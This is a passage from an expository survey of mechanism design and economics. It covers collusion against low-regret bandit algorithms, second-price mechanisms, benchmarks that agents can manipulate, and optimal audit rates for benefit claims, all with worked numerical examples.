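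Braverman and colleagues leave open whether a low-regret algorithm can also have an approximate equilibrium in which the principal does well. The algorithm in this example does. If both agents always pass on everything, neither can gain more than 312 by keeping something back, and the principal gets the full 10,000. But the agents would prefer the equilibrium in which they earn 5,000 each.

The agents don't have to be equally good. In another of Braverman and colleagues' examples, one agent receives 1 per job and the other 0.8. If they compete, the better agent has to pass on slightly more than 0.8, so it keeps about 0.2 per round and its rival gets nothing. If they pass on nothing and share the work equally, they average 0.5 and 0.4 per round.

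### When the agents cannot see each other's payments

Hiding the payments makes this arrangement harder to enforce, because an agent can no longer tell whether its rival has paid. But if the agents still see whom the principal picks, they can track their shares of the work instead.

In Braverman and colleagues' strategy for this case, each agent works out the probability p that the algorithm will pick it next and offers θ(1 − p), where θ is small. An agent that the algorithm is likely to pick therefore offers less than the others, which steers the algorithm back towards them. An agent that falls too far behind in jobs assumes somebody is cheating and hands over everything from then on.

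The principal now gets at most a constant times √(kTδ) rather than exactly zero, and no agent can gain more than a similar amount by deviating. Both amounts grow more slowly than T as long as δ does. The best agent's average reward must not exceed the runner-up's by more than 1/k of its own, or the best agent would rather outbid the others than share. With ten agents and a best average of 1, for example, the runner-up must average at least 0.9. With only two agents, Braverman and colleagues remove this condition by giving the better agent a larger share of the work.

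These bounds describe very long relationships. With two agents and a million rounds, the smallest δ the theorem allows is about 3,700, and the agents would retaliate only after falling about 366,000 jobs behind. At that length, the theorem allows such large gains from deviating that it gives little reason to expect cooperation.

*Strategic Arms with Side Communication Prevail Over Low-Regret MAB Algorithms* (Ben Yahmed, Calauzènes and Perchet, 2024) shows that the agents need even less information if they can talk. Each agent exchanges messages only with its neighbours in a network and repeatedly averages them to estimate how likely the principal is to pick it. In a simulation with ten agents and 500,000 rounds, the agents shared the work about equally and the principal collected a total reward of 105,169, or 0.21 per round, although the two best agents had average rewards of 0.9 and 0.85.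 The simulation measures how much the principal loses if the agents follow the strategy, but doesn't test whether an agent would gain by abandoning it. The theorem doesn't cover this simulation, because it allows at most six agents for 500,000 rounds.

### A mechanism that secures the second-highest average

The principal can do much better by no longer aiming for low regret. Braverman and colleagues propose a mechanism based on the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. They assume that each agent knows its own average reward.

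1. Each agent does one job, and the principal treats the amount it passes on as a report of its average.
2. The principal hires the agent with the highest report for almost all the remaining rounds, as long as it passes on exactly the second-highest report each time. If it ever fails to, the principal stops using it.
3. At the end, each agent gets a few free jobs from which it can keep everything. The number depends on its original report.

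The free jobs make honesty worthwhile. An agent with average reward μ that reports w gives up w in the first step and later gets u + ln w free jobs on average, each worth μ. The constant u is the same for every agent. The agent therefore chooses w to maximise

μ(u + ln w) − w.

The derivative with respect to w is μ/w − 1, which is zero when w = μ, so the agent does best by reporting its true average, whatever the others report. If the averages are 1 and 0.8, the principal gets just under 8,000 over 10,000 rounds, and the better agent keeps about 2,000.

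No mechanism that gives every agent a dominant strategy can guarantee more than the second-highest average in the worst case, because the best agent can always act as if it were barely better than the second-best. This limit resembles the guarantee in one-round search, which is X₂, the second-strongest agent's best outcome.

The published value of u is slightly too small, because it leaves the agent with the lowest positive average indifferent between reporting honestly and reporting zero. With two agents, this agent's report sets the price, so the principal could end up with almost nothing. Giving each agent one more free job fixes this with negligible loss.

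Even then, the incentive to report honestly is weak. With the extra job, an agent whose average is 0.8 gains only 0.8 in total by reporting honestly instead of reporting zero. If the agent reported zero, its rival would save almost 8,000, so the rival could persuade it with a bribe of 1. A dominant strategy protects the principal only when agents act separately, without paying each other.

### Is the benchmark outside the agents' control?

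The negative result is consistent with the earlier finding that a guarantee against adversaries in one-round search also holds for strategic agents. The low-regret guarantee carries over to strategic agents too, but it puts no lower limit on what the principal gets. When both agents pass nothing on to the principal, the principal's regret is zero, because neither agent offered anything the principal could have collected. An adversary who set every payment to zero would produce the same result.

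The difference comes from the benchmark. Regret compares the principal's total with what the agents chose to offer, so the agents can lower the benchmark by offering less. In one-round search, the benchmark is the first-best, which depends only on the draws. If an agent hides an outcome worth 10, the first-best still includes it, so the principal's share of the first-best falls.

An analyst can check any guarantee by holding the draws fixed, varying what the agents do, and seeing whether the benchmark changes. A funding agency that judges itself by whether it funded the best application it received fails this check, because it will always score 100 per cent, however many good projects the applicants held back.

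Arora and colleagues had already found a related problem with regret. If the other side reacts to the principal's choices, regret compares the principal's result with an impossible case where the principal chooses differently but the other side still reacts to the original choices. They proposed policy regret, which compares the principal's result with what it would have got by always making the same choice, including the other side's reactions to that choice.

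Policy regret is much harder to keep low. Arora and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do so against every adversary, because an adversary might punish the principal's first choice in every later round. If the adversary reacts only to the last m rounds, the principal can keep policy regret low by sticking with each choice for more than m rounds before judging it.

Even policy regret does not detect the agents' collusion. If the principal had always picked agent 1, agent 1 would still have passed on nothing, so policy regret is also zero. Policy regret accounts for the agents' reactions, but the agents still choose the amount it uses as a benchmark.

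| Guarantee | Benchmark | Can the agents lower it? |
|---|---|---|
| One-round threshold rule | Best outcome that any agent holds | No |
| Low regret | Total that the best single agent offered | Yes |
| Low policy regret | Total from always picking the same agent | Yes |
| Braverman and colleagues' mechanism | Second-highest true average reward | No |

A guarantee that passes the check is meaningful, but the analyst still has to examine its assumptions about the agents. For example, Braverman and colleagues' mechanism passes, but a small bribe can still defeat it.

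### What later work repairs

Later papers relax several of the mechanism's assumptions, including that agents can pass on more than they received in a round, which they may have to do when rewards vary. Ben Yahmed, Calauzènes and Perchet (2025), in *Strategic Multi-Armed Bandit Problems Under Debt-Free Reporting*, study agents who can't, such as a shop that can conceal a sale but can't invent one. Under this restriction, the principal's loss relative to the second-highest average can grow like T^(2/3) with the original approach. Their algorithm reduces the worst-case loss to the order of √(kT log T).

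It does this by dropping agents as soon as their reported averages fall clearly behind, and paying bonuses at the end. An agent that keeps too much loses work sooner, so smaller bonuses are enough to make honesty a dominant strategy. The best agent passes on everything and later receives a bonus of about its total lead over the runner-up. If the averages are 1 and 0.8, the bonus for 10,000 rounds is about 2,000, which again leaves the principal with about 8,000.

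With honest agents, the benchmark in that paper is the true second-highest average, which passes the check. Another theorem covers dishonest agents, but its benchmark is the second-highest average after they keep their share. The agents can lower that figure, and the paper acknowledges that the principal's revenue falls when they do.

Under Braverman and colleagues' mechanism, the principal drops the best agent after a single wrong payment. *Robust Performance Incentivizing Algorithms for Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents* (Esmaeili, Shin and Slivkins, 2023) shows that a similar mechanism can fail even when every agent is honest. If an agent makes a mistake on 1 per cent of its jobs, it lasts about 100 jobs on average, so the principal soon runs out of agents.

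Esmaeili and colleagues study online labour markets, where workers want as many jobs as possible for as little effort as possible. Each worker sees only its own history, so workers can't monitor each other's share of the work as the colluding agents do. If at least one worker is honest, two standard algorithms, UCB and ε-greedy, do at least as well as the best honest worker's average, apart from a loss that becomes negligible over time. This holds whatever the other workers do, and they can't lower that average.

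There are also no bad equilibria if enough workers are capable of top performance and everyone knows what that is. For example, if top performance is worth 1 and the best workers average 0.6 without extra effort, there must be more than 2/0.6 ≈ 3.3 such workers, so four are enough. If work stays below the top standard for long, one of the four can gain by raising its own performance and taking most of the jobs.

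*Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (Rontogiannis, Artola Velasco and Gomez Rodriguez, 2026) applies the second-price idea to companies that sell access to language models. Before each query, the companies bid a price for answering it. The platform scores the answers, learns which companies meet a quality standard, and increasingly sends queries to the cheapest of those. The companies don't need to know their costs in advance, because they learn them by answering queries.

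The winner's average profit per query approaches the difference between its cost and the next-cheapest qualified company's cost. If their costs are $0.01 and $0.04, the price approaches $0.04. The benchmark is the price that would result if everyone knew the true costs and qualities, so the companies can't change it by bidding differently. The analysis assumes that each company bases its bids only on the queries it has answered, which leaves out collusion based on who wins. The platform also needs at least two qualified companies, because a single qualified company receives the maximum price.

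Some other repairs work only if few agents manipulate the results. *MESHA* (2026) notes that COBRA, an earlier algorithm for strategic agents, relies on a condition that can fail when several agents manipulate their data at once.

### Repeated search with one agent

In all these models, agents decide how much value to deliver or what price to charge. The repeated delegated choice model of Hajiaghayi and colleagues is closer to one-round search, because the agent decides which solution to propose. The principal doesn't know the distributions at first and adjusts its acceptable set as it learns. The benchmark is what the best fixed acceptable set would yield if the agent always made its best immediate reply. The agent can't change this benchmark by hiding solutions.

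If the agent considers only the current round and the same solutions are available every round, the principal's regret over T rounds is at most of the order of log log T, which grows very slowly. This bound also applies when the principal meets a new agent each round, provided that all the agents have the same solutions.

A patient agent is much harder to deal with. Suppose a research group can offer the same two projects every year, one worth 6 to the agency and 3 to the group, the other worth 10 to the agency and 1 to the group. The agency doesn't know that the second project exists. If it requires a value of at least 7 one year, the group can submit nothing, giving up the 1 it would have gained from the second project. The agency may then conclude that it asked for too much and go back to accepting the first project, which gives the group 3 every year. Hajiaghayi and colleagues show that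 if the agent cares about future rounds as much as the present one, no algorithm can keep regret low.

If the agent discounts the future, the principal can recover by delaying its reactions to the agent's choices. Suppose no solution is worth more than 1 to the agent, and the agent values each round at 90 per cent of the one before. If the principal waits 70 rounds, everything the agent could gain from then on is worth less than 0.01 to it today, so the agent will not give up an acceptable solution worth 0.01 or more to mislead the principal. The method fails if the agent's gain from a solution can be extremely small, because the principal would then have to wait too long.

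Published work doesn't appear to cover repeated search with several competing agents. The only repeated model on the 2025 reading list by Hajiaghayi and Shin has a single agent. If the agency already knows the distributions, it can avoid much of the difficulty by ignoring past results and using the same threshold every year. Groups that collude to maximise their joint gain then have no reason to withhold their only acceptable project, so if the threshold accounts for collusion, the earlier guarantee of one half holds every year.

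## Designing for the worst equilibrium: audits

An analyst can assume that agents pursue their own interests but end up in whichever equilibrium is worst for the principal. This is a middle course between trusting them to settle on a convenient equilibrium and treating them as adversaries. In delegated search, this assumption can make the analysis hard and leave the principal with very little. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) applies it to a problem where the analysis is easy and the principal loses almost nothing.

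Each agent in this setting applies for a benefit rather than searching, and reports something about itself that the principal can pay to check. For example, the US Supplemental Security Income programme pays a monthly benefit only to people who report less than $2,000 in countable assets and meet other conditions. Checking every claim would be expensive, so the agency has to decide which claims to audit and how often.

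### How the audit game works

Each applicant has a type, and higher types are entitled to larger payments. An applicant who reports type k receives pay(k), whatever its true type. The principal announces in advance the probability pₖ with which it will audit a report of type k. An audit always exposes a false report, and the liar then owes a penalty, pen(k), at least as large as the payment. An applicant of type i therefore expects

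- pay(i) from telling the truth
- pay(k) − pₖ × pen(k) from falsely reporting type k.

The value the principal gets from an applicant depends on the applicant's true and reported types. The principal also collects the penalties, makes the payments and pays for the audits. There are so many applicants that no single one affects the totals, and the principal knows what share of applicants belongs to each type.

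In Das and colleagues' two-type example, half the applicants are low types, entitled to 1, and half are high types, entitled to 2. The penalty is 3 for falsely claiming to be low and 4 for falsely claiming to be high. Each audit costs 1. The agency gains 3 from a truthful low type, 4 from a truthful high type, and nothing from anyone who lies.

High types have no reason to claim the smaller payment, so the agency audits only high reports, with probability p. A low type expects 1 from the truth and 2 − 4p from a lie. These are equal when p is 1/4. The agency's average per applicant is

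- ½(3 − 1) + ½(4 − 2 − p) = 2 − p/2 if low types tell the truth
- ½(0 − 2 + 4p − p) + ½(4 − 2 − p) = p if they lie.

| High reports audited | What low types do | Agency gets per applicant |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | Lie | 0.24 |
| 25% | Either | 0.25 if all lie, 1.875 if none do |
| 25.1% | Tell the truth | 1.8745 |
| 26% | Tell the truth | 1.87 |
| 30% | Tell the truth | 1.85 |

At an audit rate of exactly 25 per cent, the agency can count on only 0.25 in the worst equilibrium. A slightly higher rate removes that equilibrium. With 1,000 applicants, raising the rate from 25 to 26 per cent adds five audits, which cost 5 in total and protect the agency from a loss of 1,625.

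However, there is no best audit rate, because for any rate above 25 per cent, a lower rate still above 25 per cent saves a little more. The agency can get as close to 1.875 as it likes but can't reach it, so Das and colleagues look for rates that bring the agency within a chosen small distance of that limit.

### Self-interested applicants and hostile ones

A low-type applicant lies only if lying leaves it at least as well off as telling the truth. The applicants don't want to harm the agency, despite the word "adversarial" in the paper's title. Hostile applicants would require much more auditing.

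| Assumption about applicants | Low reports audited | High reports audited | Agency can secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested, in the best equilibrium | None | 25% | 1.875 |
| Self-interested, in the worst equilibrium | None | Just over 25% | Just under 1.875 |
| Do the most harm they can while still expecting to gain something | 33.3% | 50% | 1.583 |
| Do the most harm they can at any cost to themselves | 100% | 100% | 1 |

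The third assumption most closely matches the adversarial agents in delegated search. These applicants would lie even when telling the truth would earn them more, so the agency has to audit until lying has no expected gain. It must also audit low reports, because a hostile high type would accept a smaller payment in order to be misclassified. Planning for hostility costs the agency at least 0.29 per applicant here, compared with almost nothing for planning for the worst equilibrium.

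### Finding good audit rates with many types

With more types, the agency has to choose many audit rates at once. The problem remains manageable because the expected payoff from a false report doesn't depend on who makes it, so the same false report is best for every liar. Applicants lie if they are entitled to less than that report's expected payoff and tell the truth if they are entitled to more.

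Suppose there are three types, low, middle and high, with payments of 1, 2 and 3 and penalties of 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. If the agency audits 20 per cent of middle and high reports, falsely claiming to be a middle type is worth 2 − 0.2 × 3.5 = 1.3, and falsely claiming to be a high type is worth 3 − 0.2 × 4.5 = 2.1. So low and middle types both claim to be high, and high types tell the truth.

The audits of middle reports are wasted here, because nobody makes such a report. More generally, there is no point in making one lie much less attractive than another, since applicants respond only to the best lie available. Das and colleagues therefore equalise the audit rates, so that every lie that needs deterring has about the same expected payoff, u. The required rate for report k is

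pₖ = (pay(k) − u) / pen(k).

The agency audits slightly more than 28.6 per cent of middle reports and 44.4 per cent of high reports, so that every lie is worth just under 1 and everyone tells the truth.

The agency may instead prefer to tolerate some lying. If it wants low types to claim to be middle types while everyone else is truthful, it can choose any u between 1 and 2 and make the middle report very slightly more attractive to liars than the high one. Agents behave the same way throughout this range. The audit rates and the agency's utility change linearly with u, so the agency needs to compare only the two ends of the range. With u just above 1, it audits almost 28.6 per cent of middle reports and 44.4 per cent of high ones. With u just below 2, it audits almost no middle reports and about 22.2 per cent of high ones.

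The same argument applies to every choice of which types lie and which report they use. With m types, this leaves m(m + 1) policies to compare, or 110 for ten types. Trying every combination of whole-number percentages would mean comparing about 10²⁰ policies.

Evaluating all the candidates directly takes time proportional to m⁴. Das and colleagues reduce this to m² by keeping running totals, and no algorithm can do better in general because reading the table of the principal's values already takes that long. Coniglio and colleagues' result that planning for the worst equilibrium is NP-hard with two followers doesn't apply here, because the followers' payoffs in their model depend on each other's actions.

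The search sometimes shows that honesty isn't worth enforcing. In the two-type example, suppose only 5 per cent of applicants are low types. Auditing just over a quarter of high reports yields about 1.76 per applicant, while auditing nobody and letting the low types lie yields 1.8. Larger penalties reduce the auditing needed to enforce honesty. If the penalty for falsely claiming the high payment doubled to 8, the agency could halve its audits without changing anyone's incentives.

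### When the agency doesn't know the mix of types

The list of candidate policies depends on the payments and penalties but not on how common each type is. An agency that doesn't know the shares can therefore treat the candidates as the machines in a bandit problem and learn which one works best. Das and colleagues use EXP3, the algorithm from the previous section, and allow the shares to change arbitrarily from round to round. With n applicants in each of T rounds, the agency's regret is at most of the order of

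n√(T m² log m).

This bound on average regret per round halves when the number of rounds quadruples. Each candidate also falls slightly short of the value it approximates. The algorithm halves this shortfall every round, so the total loss from it stays small.

The benchmark is what the best fixed audit rates would have yielded, assuming the worst equilibrium in every round. Applicants can't lower this benchmark by behaving differently, so the guarantee passes the check from the previous section. But the guarantee assumes that applicants treat each round separately, unlike the patient research group in that section.

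### Audits that respond to the reports

The agency could also wait for the reports before deciding how many to audit. Das and colleagues prove that, under two conditions, waiting doesn't raise the value the agency can guarantee.

Under any rule the agency uses, applicants in equilibrium face a particular set of audit rates. A responsive rule therefore can't yield more than the best equilibrium under the best fixed rates, which yields 1.875 in the two-type example. Fixed rates can already get arbitrarily close to this value.

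A responsive rule can reach 1.875 exactly. The agency announces that it will audit a quarter of high reports if exactly half the applicants report being high, and everyone otherwise. Widespread lying would change the proportions and trigger the full audit, so it can't be an equilibrium. This works only because the model has a continuum of applicants. With 100 applicants drawn at random, exactly half would be high types only 8 per cent of the time. The agency would audit everyone the rest of the time, and its average would drop to about 1.07, a problem that fixed rates don't have.

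One of the conditions is that no single applicant can noticeably change the proportions. The other is that penalties must not rise faster, in percentage terms, than payments:

pay(l) / pay(k) ≥ pen(l) / pen(k) whenever l is a higher type than k.

In the example, the payment doubles from the low type to the high type while the penalty rises by only a third. Any penalty equal to a multiple of the payment plus a fixed charge also qualifies, as under Virginia's rule that drivers who evade a toll owe the toll and a fee of up to $100. When liars are indifferent between two false reports, this condition ensures that the principal prefers the lower one. All liars then make the same report in the best equilibrium, which fixed rates can bring about. If penalties rise faster than payments, liars may have to make different reports in the best equilibrium, and the proof no longer applies.

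### Why protection is so cheap

Under fixed audit rates, an applicant's expected payoff depends on its type, its report and the announced rates, not on other applicants' reports. There can be several equilibria only if some applicants are exactly indifferent between reports. In the worst equilibrium, they all choose the report that is worse for the agency. They don't have to coordinate to do this, and a tiny increase in the audit rate gives each of them a reason to switch.

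Similarly, in games with one leader and one follower, the leader can secure practically the same value for almost all payoffs, whether the follower breaks ties for or against it. *Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) attributes this result to von Stengel and Zamir. *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* (2018) deals with exceptions, in which a defender can't always get the attacker to choose the defender's preferred target by slightly changing its patrols.

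Bulinski and colleagues warn that when the leader's best commitment involves randomising, as a 25 per cent audit rate does, the follower almost always has another best reply that is worse for the leader. Staying very close to such a commitment is risky if followers make small mistakes. At an audit rate of 25.1 per cent, a low type loses only 0.004 by lying, so an applicant who slightly underestimates the rate will lie.

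The agency can widen the margin with little loss of utility. If applicants might lie whenever lying reduces their utility by less than δ, the agency needs an audit rate of ¼ + δ/4, which reduces its own utility by δ/8 per applicant. To allow for errors of δ = 0.2, it audits 30 per cent of high reports and still gets a utility of 1.85.

### When applicants affect each other

Protection can be much more expensive if the agency has a fixed audit budget. Suppose it has 1,000 applicants and has already paid for 200 audits. If everyone is truthful, 500 applicants report a high type and the agency can audit 40 per cent of them, more than enough to deter lying. But if everyone reports a high type, it can audit only 20 per cent. A lie is worth 2 − 0.2 × 4 = 1.2 to a low type, compared with 1 for the truth, so it is also an equilibrium for every low type to lie. In that equilibrium, the agency gets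 0.4 per applicant instead of 2.

Low types now strictly prefer to lie if the others do, so a tiny adjustment won't make them report truthfully. Das and colleagues show that the agency must be able to afford more than 250 audits, enough to check over a quarter of the reports if everyone claims the high payment. If applicants were truthful, it would need to carry out only about 125.

Changing the order of enforcement can reduce the capacity required. *Using Divide and Conquer to Improve Tax Collection* (Chassang, Del Carpio and Kapon, 2022) studies a government that can forcibly collect from only a few of the people who owe it money. Suppose 100 people owe 10 each, the government can collect from ten of them, and anyone can settle in advance for 9. If the government picks its targets at random, everyone settling is an equilibrium, but so is nobody settling, because each person then expects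 to lose only 1. If it publishes a priority order, the first ten people settle because they know they would otherwise be targeted. The next ten then move to the front and settle too, and so on down the list.

In Chassang and colleagues' laboratory experiments, the priority order raised collection only when participants received updates on their current rank. The argument also weakens if some people can't pay, because collecting from them uses up capacity.

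The agency with 200 audits could use the same idea. It would go through the applicants in an announced order, auditing 26 per cent of high reports until the budget ran out. Even if the first 600 applicants all claimed to be high types, the agency would need only about 156 audits for them. The low types in this group therefore tell the truth, because they can't rely on the budget running out, and the group then needs only about 78 audits. That leaves about 122 for the other 400 applicants, who would need 104 on average even if they all claimed to be high.

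What the principal knows about the applicants also matters. In Bassetto and Phelan's *Tax Riots* (2006), households report their income, and a government with limited audit capacity checks some of those that claim to be poor. The tax plan that would be best if everyone were honest has another equilibrium, in which every household claims to be poor. If the government knows that each household has an even chance of being poor, it can threaten much harsher treatment of low reports whenever they exceed 50.2 per cent of all reports. With a million honest households, low reports would exceed that share by chance only about once in 30,000 times, so the threat does almost no harm. But if the true share of poor households could be anything up to 100 per cent, the government can't tell mass lying from widespread poverty. The threat would then often hurt households that are truly poor, and the harm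 remains substantial however large the population is.

Protection is also expensive when it relies on rewards the principal actually has to pay. *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production* (Ichihashi, Li and Zou, 2026) studies researchers whose reports help the principal judge each other's work. Using all the reports to set everyone's pay would be cheapest, but a researcher who expects colleagues to shirk may then shirk too. To rule this out, the principal first makes sure the researcher whose work it can judge best will work, then uses that researcher's report to judge the next, and so on. It can't use later reports to judge earlier researchers, so it has to pay larger bonuses.

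With several followers who affect each other, a small adjustment to the leader's commitment may not help. In one of Coniglio and colleagues' examples, the leader gets 200 in the best equilibrium if it randomises equally between two actions. Any small change to these odds eliminates that equilibrium and leaves the leader with about 50. A leader who plans for the worst equilibrium chooses a completely different commitment and gets 100.

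Delegated search can have the same problem. In the grant call where two agents, each with 50 elements, proposed their worst outcomes, each agent strictly preferred to do so given the other's proposal. A different tie-breaking rule would therefore not have helped. The principal needed a high threshold, which it could set only if it knew the distribution.
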